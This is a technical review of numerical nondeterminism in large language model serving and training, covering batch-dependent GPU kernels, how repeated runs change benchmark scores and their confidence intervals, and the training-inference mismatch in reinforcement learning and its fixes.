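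Better evidence comes from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a serving system from researchers at Nanjing University and Tencent. It kept the standard matrix-multiplication kernels but ran them at a constant batch size while the model generated its answer. It also fixed the order of additions in attention and between GPUs. Three large models then produced identical tokens and probabilities for each of 32 prompts, whether the prompt ran alone or with the other 31. If random thread order had been affecting the matrix multiplications, a constant batch size would not have removed the variation. The answers were at most eight tokens long, but comparing the probabilities would have revealed differences too small to change the tokens.

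### How other users' requests change an answer

With *continuous batching*, a server adds new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change many times while the model writes one answer.

As in the earlier bfloat16 example, a kernel may split each sum between several cores when a small batch would leave some of them idle. Engineers call this *Split-K* in matrix multiplication and *Split-KV* in attention. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output matrix, which contains 64 tiles of 128 by 128. With one tile per core, the matrix would occupy only 64 of an H100's 132 cores, so a fast kernel splits the sums as well. For very small batches, the fastest kernels may also use different multiplication instructions, which can add the products in a different order.

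Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, reproduce the code of one such kernel. It computes attention over *pages*, which are blocks of the key-value cache. When requests average between four and 31 pages, the kernel divides 264 by eight times the batch size, rounds up, and splits each request's pages into that many parts. When they average 32 pages or more, it starts from 528 instead. A request with 30 pages would be handled as follows:

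| Requests in the batch | Average pages per request | Parts | Pages in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 16 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 33 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 9 | 3 or 4 |

The kernel sums each part separately and then combines the results. The order of additions for one request therefore depends on the number and length of the other requests in the batch.

AI agents wrote the kernels in this study. Of the 83 released kernels for which batch invariance made sense, 19 did not have it. Kernels in widely used software have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues list these properties for the kernels in their own system:

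| Kernel | Result depends on batch size | Result depends on position in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, RMSNorm, softmax | Yes | No |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes | No |
| FlashAttention with Split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention without Split-KV | No | No |

Other users' text never enters the calculation for a request, but having their requests in the same batch can change how the kernel rounds it. In one sense the server is still deterministic, because it would return the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches. Users can't arrange this because they don't control who else is using the service. Thinking Machines points out that servers running on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism, but it takes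 this claim from the Thinking Machines post, so it is not independent support.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

A tiny rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied, as "know" and "have" were in the earlier example. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Using greedy decoding and writing 1,000 tokens each time, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

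All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". From then on, the model was continuing two different texts. That split accounts for only two of the 80 versions, so the other 78 came from later near-ties.

When Thinking Machines replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. This shows that the kernels caused the variation. Together with the matrix test and the *CoRun* results, it makes batch size the most likely reason. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the rate of 80 versions per 1,000 answers can't be generalized.

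Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to a tie to change, a 1,000-token answer would stay the same about 90% of the time, and a 30,000-token answer only 5% of the time. Reasoning models are therefore especially likely to give different outputs, because they write out long chains of steps before they answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested such a model, with seven billion weights, on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems. They used greedy decoding and ran every problem on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, the model's answers to more than 90% of the problems diverged between combinations. In float32, answers to only 2.2% diverged, usually much later in the text.

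### How far the probabilities move

Comparing finished texts reveals only the rounding differences large enough to change a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities to measure the variation before it reached the text. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights in bfloat16 on three types of NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910. Each batch contained one of ten test questions and one to 15 other questions.

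The researchers ran each setting 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each position. They stopped comparing once any run chose a different token, because after that the runs would have been continuing different texts. For about 90% of the recorded tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached five percentage points.

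The small typical difference is misleading, because most of the ten likeliest tokens have a probability close to zero and can barely change. The raw scores, before the softmax function, varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens. Softmax then shrinks the variation near 0 and 1. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the difference between their scores:

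p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

If rounding raises z₁ − z₂ by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues measured substantial variation for probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and very little outside that range. Rounding therefore matters most where the model has several plausible ways to continue. They suggest that developers could estimate how vulnerable an answer is from the probabilities in a single run.

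Rounding also affects answers generated by random sampling. Suppose the decoder picks the first of two tokens whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below that token's probability. If the random number is 0.51, the decoder picks the second token when the first token's probability is 0.50, and the first token when it is 0.525. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the decoder draw the same random numbers every time. Hydari and Iqbal note that in hosted services a seed usually can't remove variation caused by batching.

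Fu's team found that the amount of variation was similar on all four chips and for models from 270 million to 12 billion weights, but grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues reported more variation with smaller batches. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Fu's team compared repeated runs on one GPU, while Yuan's comparison of batch sizes also varied the number of GPUs. Each team suggests a reason for its result, but neither tested its explanation.

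The experiment also can't show which of several possible causes produced the variation. Each setting had a fixed batch size, so a change in the number of requests at the start can't explain differences among its 50 runs. The other questions in the batch may have differed in length, or some answers may have finished earlier, and either would change how much work the kernels had to divide. Fu and colleagues list thread scheduling as another possible cause.

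### Cached text, divided prompts and expert routing

Before a model writes its first token, it processes the whole prompt in a stage called *prefill*. Servers save time with *prefix caching*, which reuses the keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text. They may also use *chunked prefill*, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that it doesn't hold up other users. Both methods change how many tokens attention processes at once, which can change the order of additions.

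Thinking Machines illustrates this with a kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. A text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache, some kernels process them separately from the 48 new ones. The cached tokens then take three blocks and the new ones take two, with the last block of each set half full. This changes how the kernel groups the numbers it adds, so repeating a question on an otherwise idle server could change the answer if the first request left its prompt in the cache.

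Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small *router* scores the sub-networks, or experts, for every token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 2.0001 and 2.0000, a change in the last digits can send the token to the other expert, which has different weights and may return a very different result. Zhang and colleagues say that this makes nondeterminism much more severe in mixture-of-experts models. Their reproducibility tests do not measure the effect, because none of the four models tested is a mixture-of-experts model.

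Hydari and Iqbal also list expert load as a source of variation. For example, if a server limits how many tokens each expert processes at a time, other users' tokens might fill an expert's quota and change how the server handles a request.

### GPU count, GPU model and software version

Companies often split a large model across several GPUs. In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues explain why the number of GPUs can change the results of some layers but not others.

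If GPUs divide a matrix so that each one computes different output entries, each sum is computed on a single GPU, and the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. But attention and feed-forward layers both end with a matrix multiplication that splits each sum across GPUs. If an output entry is the sum of 4,096 products, two GPUs add 2,048 each and eight GPUs add 512 each. An all-reduce then combines the partial sums. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes how the additions are grouped, which changes the rounding.

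Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions only within each GPU, so outputs can still change when a model is split across a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran the same competition mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and the outputs differed between all four configurations. Dividing a model by giving different layers to different GPUs does not affect the result because it doesn't split any sums.

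The output can also depend on the type of GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has matrix-multiplication instructions that other generations lack, so kernels written for it may add numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more variation in token probabilities on NVIDIA's A100 than on its L40S, and more with four GPUs than with two. Software updates can also change the output. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider is running the model it claims to run, lists the version of NVIDIA's CUDA software and the choice of kernel as sources of variation.

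People who run a model on their own machines can keep the GPU type, GPU count and software the same, but users of a hosted service generally can't and may not know when any of these changes. Hydari and Iqbal add that the provider may send the same prompt to different machines or update the model without telling users.

### Network topology and scale in training

Training has all these sources of variation and several more. The backward pass can use atomic adds, and the all-reduce that averages the gradients may add them in a different order from run to run.

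If three GPUs hold the bfloat16 gradients 256, 1 and 1 for the same weight, the total is 256 or 258 depending on the order in which they are added, as in the first section. A common form of all-reduce passes partial sums around a ring of GPUs. It starts the sums for different parts of the gradient list at different GPUs, so a gradient's position in the list can determine which GPU's value comes first.

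The communication software may also change the order when the network changes. Zheng and colleagues report that a failed network card or a fluctuation in bandwidth can cause NVIDIA's communication library to use a different number of parallel channels or a different algorithm, such as a tree instead of a ring. They trained the same model with the same data and settings on five network topologies for about 100 steps. The loss on the other four topologies differed from the loss on the first by up to roughly 0.01.

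Newer hardware removes part of the problem. Some NVIDIA switches sum data as it passes between GPUs, and Thinking Machines notes that this is deterministic on Hopper GPUs with recent software and on newer Blackwell GPUs. Zheng and colleagues say that network communication between servers remains nondeterministic. ByteDance therefore fixes the all-reduce algorithm and the number of channels during training instead of letting the library adapt them.

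ByteDance's researchers ran a training configuration on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Moving from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than the defective GPU did, and some differences in the experiment exceeded 1. The researchers attribute the effect of scale to the training software, which divides the model and combines operations differently depending on the number of GPUs.

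Rounding alone is unlikely to change a loss by that much. Doubling the number of GPUs can also change how a program distributes the training data, so each step may use different examples, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Either way, engineers who suspect a defective GPU in a job with thousands of chips can't check by rerunning the job at a smaller scale and comparing the losses, because the change of scale can affect the loss more than the fault does.

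## How nondeterminism changes benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers often ask each question once, using greedy decoding, and publish a single score. Rounding differences can change a model's text and therefore which questions it gets right.

AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition mathematics problems, is a common test for reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on it with greedy decoding, using the same 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size as in the MATH500 tests. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations.

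| Model | Score in bfloat16 | Score in float32 | Answer length in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the standard deviation of the first model's scores, though it could be read as the gap between the best and worst. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst.

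If the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The measured standard deviation is about as high as independent chance could produce. With only 12 scores, though, the true value could be roughly 6 to 16 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only 1.04 points.

The zeros for float32 do not guarantee identical results on other hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran seven float32 matrix multiplications with NVIDIA's standard kernels on an A100, an L40S and an H100 (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). None gave bitwise identical results on all three GPUs. The differences were about 10,000 times smaller than bfloat16 rounding errors, so they rarely changed a token.

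### Why long answers amplify a small difference

The first reasoning model's answers diverged on all 30 AIME problems, on average after about 46 tokens. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the shared opening would be less than 0.5% of the text, and the model would have thousands of later opportunities to choose another method or make a mistake. The other two models also diverged early, but they wrote much shorter answers. They probably also solved few of these problems, which would keep their scores stable.

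In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) twice asked an agent using the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the test. Runs of an agent diverge faster than runs of a chatbot because each action also changes what the agent reads next.

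### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation that users of hosted models see. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 5 to 15 points.

They also counted how often all ten runs agreed, both on the exact text and on the chosen answer. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, produced these results:

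| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering three objects | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 69% |

On the ordering task, the answers almost never changed between runs, although the wording often did. In college mathematics, half the answers changed at least once. GPT-4o scores 88% there if a question counts as correct when any of the ten runs got it right, and 44% if all ten must be right. Both measures combine answers across runs, so the paper's largest gap between them, about 70 points, doesn't mean that any model's score moved that much from one run to another.

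Longer outputs were less stable. Atil's team also ran a small Llama model on its own GPUs without the usual serving optimizations, and the model's output was deterministic. The team speculated that techniques such as continuous batching caused the variation in hosted models. The Thinking Machines experiment described in the previous section later provided direct evidence for this explanation.

### Variation in agent benchmarks

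In 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues extended these measurements to agents. They tested three models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a higher setting, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation, and one combination's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

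A small number of tasks may cause most of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that a model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the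 time.

Rounding causes only part of this variation. Most of these agents sampled tokens randomly by design, and providers of hosted models can change their software or hardware between runs. The temperature-zero results from Bjarnason's team come closest to isolating numerical effects, although the agents' tools can also behave differently from run to run.

### When identical training produces different models

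Nondeterminism during training changes the model itself. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier 16 times on the same type of GPU with the same data, software and random seeds. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. They cite a published method that claimed a 0.8-point improvement over the same network, much less than the 2.9-point spread in overall accuracy between their identical runs. Of 225 papers they reviewed that trained and tested models, only about a fifth had repeated their training runs.

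In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the data, from variation caused by hardware and software. Hardware and software variation alone gave overall accuracy a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.31 points. Sixteen normally distributed scores span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so the 2.9-point range that Pham's team found corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, more than twice the 0.31-point maximum. Some of the gap arises because Pham's team reported its most variable network.

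Both teams found much larger variation within parts of the test set than in overall accuracy. On a dataset of face photographs, results for men and for older people varied most between Zhuang's runs, because the training data contained few positive examples from these groups. Overall accuracy can therefore look stable while results for a small group change from one training run to the next.

The original source of a difference between training runs matters little because training amplifies almost any early difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that nondeterminism in low-level software could make models differ as much as starting from different random weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes short training runs that were identical except for a slight change to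 one starting weight. The resulting models disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Ma's team at Amazon also found this amplification with hardware errors.

### Calculating an interval from repeated runs

Repeated runs show whether a gap between two models is larger than the noise. Suppose two models each take a 30-question test five times, with these numbers of correct answers:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
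|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 19 (63.3%) | 1.58 |
| Model B | 20 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 20 (66.7%) | 1.58 |

A 95% confidence interval for a model's average is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier from standard tables, 2.78 for five runs. For model A this gives 19 ± 1.96 correct answers, or 56.8% to 69.9%.

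The gap between the models is one answer, or 3.3 points. Its standard error is √(s²/5 + s²/5), which is 1.0 answer, and the multiplier for two groups of five is 2.31. The interval for the gap runs from −1.3 to 3.3 answers, or −4.4 to 11.0 points. Since it includes zero, these runs don't show that model B is better. If each model had been tested only once and scored as it did in run 5, model A would have led by 10 points.

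The number of runs that each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

In this case, that gives 40 runs each. For SWE-bench Verified, where the median standard deviation was 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes nine runs to detect a two-point gap and 36 to detect a one-point gap.

These formulas assume that scores are roughly normally distributed. That held for 11 of the 12 settings in the SWE-bench study, but Atil's team found clearly non-normal scores on college mathematics, which had only 100 questions. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. A new set of 30 questions would add about nine points of uncertainty for a model that scores 63%.

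An interval computed from repeated runs can also be misleadingly narrow if every run uses the same configuration. On a fully deterministic system, five runs would give identical scores and an interval of zero width, even though another type of GPU might give a different score. Evaluators who want to know how much a result depends on the hardware have to vary the hardware between runs.

### What evaluators require

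Some benchmarks now set a minimum number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, asks for at least three. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, requires at least five public attempts per task. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, such minimums give these intervals for a single model's average:

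| Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 3.7 points |
| 5 | ± 1.9 points |
| 10 | ± 1.1 points |

Three runs therefore can't support a claim of a two-point improvement. *ORAgentBench* (2026) accordingly presents the standard deviations from its three runs as descriptive statistics, not confidence intervals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to measure the variation in their own setup before treating a gain of two or three points as real.

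Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting how many tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts and how many it solves every time. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. For sampled answers, Yuan's team recommends reporting the average score, the average answer length and error bars over several runs.

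### Harmless variation and systematic shifts

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish three kinds of stability: producing the same bits every time, the same distribution of outputs, or outputs with the same meaning. They argue that evaluators should aim for the last two, because a single deterministic answer doesn't show how often a model would fail. By that standard, GPT-4o's changing wording on the ordering task was harmless, but a configuration that lowers the average score over many runs is not, because more runs won't remove the difference.

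Bjarnason's team found that temperature changed one coding model's average score but had no detectable effect on another's. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. With ten runs at each setting and a standard deviation of 1.0 point in both, the 11-point gap is about 25 times its standard error, so the temperature setting clearly caused it. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and 63.8% at its two temperature settings, a gap of about half a standard error.

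Yuan's greedy-decoding results include only one score per configuration, so a low score might reflect a persistent effect of that configuration or one unlucky set of near-ties. The sampled results suggest that much of the variation averages out. For the first reasoning model in bfloat16, the standard deviation across configurations was 1.7 points when each score averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when it averaged 64.

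A hidden difference in the input can also look like numerical noise. Cooper's team found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. As a result, the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to depend on the GPU until the team held the date constant.

### How noise hides a real fault

Evaluators who expect scores to vary by several points may dismiss a fault that lowers them by the same amount. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (Niimi, 2026) describes a bug in PyTorch's software for Apple GPUs that returns wrong results for some matrix multiplications with more than about 4.3 billion numbers. In a program that sorted text into three sentiment classes, one oversized batch corrupted a third of the outputs. Overall accuracy fell by only seven points, less than the standard deviation of the first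 model's AIME scores. On the affected texts, the program missed almost every example of two of the three classes without giving an error message.

Repeating the test would not have exposed this bug. Niimi reproduced the faulty multiplications on a second Apple computer with a different chip, and all 6,156 results matched, including the wrong values. More runs would have made the wrong score look more reliable by narrowing the interval around it.

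Separate scores for each class would have revealed the collapse. A drop in one class is a reason to check the program's outputs against an independent calculation, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, as the camel results show.

An intermittent hardware fault can be even harder to detect. In the earlier example, one faulty GPU among eight lowered a score by 0.6 points. If the score's standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points, then by the formula above, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 98 runs with the faulty GPU and 98 without it.

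## When the generating program and the training program disagree in reinforcement learning

Rounding differences can also disrupt training when one program writes the training data and another learns from it. This is common in *reinforcement learning*, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after it has learned from ordinary text. The model writes several answers to each question, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final number is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for that question. The trainer makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of other answers less likely:

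update = sum over tokens of advantage × gradient of log p(token)

Generating answers takes a large share of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers usually do it with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute the updates with a separate training program. Both programs load the same weights and should give every token the same probability. But the inference program generates one token at a time while the training program processes whole answers at once, and the two use different kernels, so they round differently. The resulting difference in probabilities is called *training-inference mismatch*.

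The two programs usually assign almost the same probability to a token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them on an answer from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Their probabilities nearly matched at most positions, but after "The problem states" the generator produced "that", while the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In a smaller model, the two probabilities for a single token sometimes differed by a factor of about 2.7.

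### How a small gap biases the update

The update formula assumes that the answers came from the trainer's own probabilities. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens and the choice has no effect on the reward, so a correct update would on average leave their probabilities alone. The trainer gives each token 50%, but the generator gives the first one 52%. Let z be the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. The gradient of log p with respect to z is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Averaged over the generator's choices, it is

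0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02

instead of zero. The trainer therefore favours the first token if the advantage is positive and the second if it is negative, although neither token was better.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift. It moves the trainer's probabilities towards the generator's in partial answers that tend to succeed, and away from them in partial answers that tend to fail. They found that the numerical gap stays roughly constant during training, so it biases every update by a similar amount.

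The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the *importance ratio*, the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. In the example, the ratios are 0.50/0.52 = 0.96 for the first token and 0.50/0.48 = 1.04 for the second. The two contributions then cancel.

### Thousands of tiny gaps

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower than the generator's at every token, the ratio for a 5,000-token answer would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Gaps in opposite directions only partly cancel, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does.

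*KL divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ, measures this systematic part. Here it is the average of log(generator's probability ÷ trainer's probability) over the tokens the generator wrote, and it is zero if the two programs agree exactly. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured 0.00065 per token for a model with 1.5 billion weights in bfloat16. Its answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the divergence totaled about 3.7 per answer, and the trainer's probability for a typical answer was about a 39th of the generator's.

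Correcting for the whole answer is exact in theory, but it makes training unstable. The ratios must average 1 over all the answers the generator could write, so if most are far below 1, a few must be far above it, and those few answers dominate the update. Yao, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed *truncated importance sampling*, which corrects each token separately and caps its ratio. Several open-source training frameworks adopted it. The cap brings back some of the bias, and correcting each token separately ignores the two programs' disagreement about how likely the preceding text was.

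Mixture-of-experts models need a cap even on single-token ratios, because a rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the two programs. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps in one such model and calculated that exact ratios would make the upper bound on the update's random error more than 20 times as large as with no correction. They propose a tighter cap for tokens the trainer considers nearly certain, since a large ratio there signals an unusually large disagreement between the programs. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections they compared.

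### Three training runs at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines tested the effect of the mismatch by training a model on mathematics problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the third run, it used its batch-invariant kernels and changed the training program to match, so the generator and the trainer computed bitwise identical probabilities.

| Run | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
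| No correction | Collapsed partway through | Spiked at about the same time |
| Importance weighting | Training proceeded smoothly | About 0.001, with occasional spikes |
| Bitwise identical programs | Training proceeded smoothly | 0 throughout |

The run without correction also had a large spike in its loss around step 318. The other two runs trained smoothly, which suggests that the mismatch contributed to the collapse, but the results do not show that exact agreement works better than importance weighting. The experiment had only one run of each kind.

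Estimates of the KL divergence do not always rise before a collapse. Many reinforcement learning methods take several steps on the same answers and limit how far each token's probability moves from its old value. In one Qwen3-1.7B experiment in the *Diagnosing* paper, the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself. The reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the KL estimates barely changed, because they compared the trainer with itself. In another run, which used the generator's recorded probabilities instead, the estimates rose noticeably, but the reward also fell to about 0.4.

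### Replacing bfloat16 with float16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the root cause of the mismatch is bfloat16's coarse rounding. Float16 rounds eight times more finely, so small differences between the two programs are less likely to change a result. Its narrow range is less of a problem in reinforcement learning because earlier training has stabilized the size of the model's numbers. Small gradients can still round to zero, so the trainer scales them up during the backward pass, as Xia's team did to limit the damage from bit flips.

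The researchers tested the idea on 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights initially solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring accuracy on them close to 100%. They compared float16 with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and with two corrected versions of GRPO. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training frameworks.

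| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a ratio for each answer, discarding answers above a limit | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic update with importance weighting | float16 | 99% | Stable |

Float16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller, after which the choice of training method made almost no difference. Before training, the model scored about the same in float16, bfloat16 and float32, which suggests that float16 helped by making the two programs agree more closely rather than by improving the answers directly. The evidence that float16 prevents collapse is strong, because the pattern also appeared in a Llama-based model and in partial fine-tuning. The paper also reports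 a higher AIME 2024 score with float16, 39% against 34% for the best bfloat16 method, but a five-point gap on a 30-question test is weaker evidence because such scores vary a lot between runs.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that float16 may not always be the best choice, because very large models might produce numbers outside its range, although they expect that engineers can solve this. They also found that bfloat16 training became stable when the generator used float32, but generating answers then took nearly three times as long.

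Ke and colleagues later questioned whether bfloat16 itself is to blame. They kept bfloat16 and changed only whether each program used *compilation*, which merges several operations into one kernel. A merged kernel can hold intermediate results in float32 and round once at the end, while separate kernels round after each operation. Training was stable when both programs used compilation or neither did, and collapsed when only one did.

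They then changed only the trainer's step that encodes each token's position in its attention queries and keys. Keeping that step's intermediate results in float32, as the generator did, prevented collapse in all four models they tested and slowed the training calculations by only 0.9% to 2.0%. In the three models where they measured it, the KL divergence before training fell by just 3% to 22%, so the average divergence is a poor guide to which rounding differences matter. All the models were from the Qwen family and trained only on mathematics, so other models or tasks may be sensitive to rounding in a different step.

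Higher precision on one side can also create a mismatch. Hugging Face's *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* (2026) describes how this mismatch keeps training from converging in a system that generates in bfloat16 and trains in float32. Ke and colleagues also cite a proposal to leave the numerics unchanged and lower the learning rate when answer length signals that training is about to become unstable.

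### Making both programs agree in every bit

In November 2025 the developers of vLLM and of TorchTitan, a training program, published an open-source system in which the two programs agree exactly. They checked every kernel in the model's forward pass, made TorchTitan use the same ones as vLLM, and wrote matching backward passes. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports training Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics with a KL divergence of exactly zero between the two programs. Over 100 steps, the model learned faster and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower. The system kept two copies of the model's code, so a small change to either could break the agreement.

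Training often splits a model across a different number of GPUs than generation does, which changes how additions are grouped and can therefore change the results. Zhang and colleagues removed this source of mismatch with kernels that add numbers in the same order within and across GPUs, and reached zero divergence between vLLM and a trainer.

Newer systems are faster. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system that gives both programs one specification of every choice that can affect rounding and checks that each follows it. With this system, a training step for a mixture-of-experts model on eight H100 GPUs took 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225). Some models are harder to align because they process text in sequence during generation but in parallel chunks during training. An earlier exact method made the trainer process text in sequence too, which slowed training two- to threefold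 on mathematics and about fivefold on command-line tasks.

### Is exact agreement necessary?

Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* argues that developers should eliminate the gap between the two programs, because importance sampling only adds variance. Jiang relays the company's account of a training run on GLM-5.2 in which the KL divergence was about 0.013, clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run in which the two programs matched bit for bit discarded no tokens and stayed stable. Fireworks AI sells training infrastructure with bitwise matching. The KL divergence of 0.013 is also about 13 times the typical value in the Thinking Machines run with importance weighting.

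The strongest independent evidence that the mismatch alone can harm training comes from the *Diagnosing* paper's VeXact system, whose generator matches the trainer bit for bit. In one test, a model with about 30 billion weights learned from each batch of answers only once. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but kept improving and reached 0.753 with VeXact.

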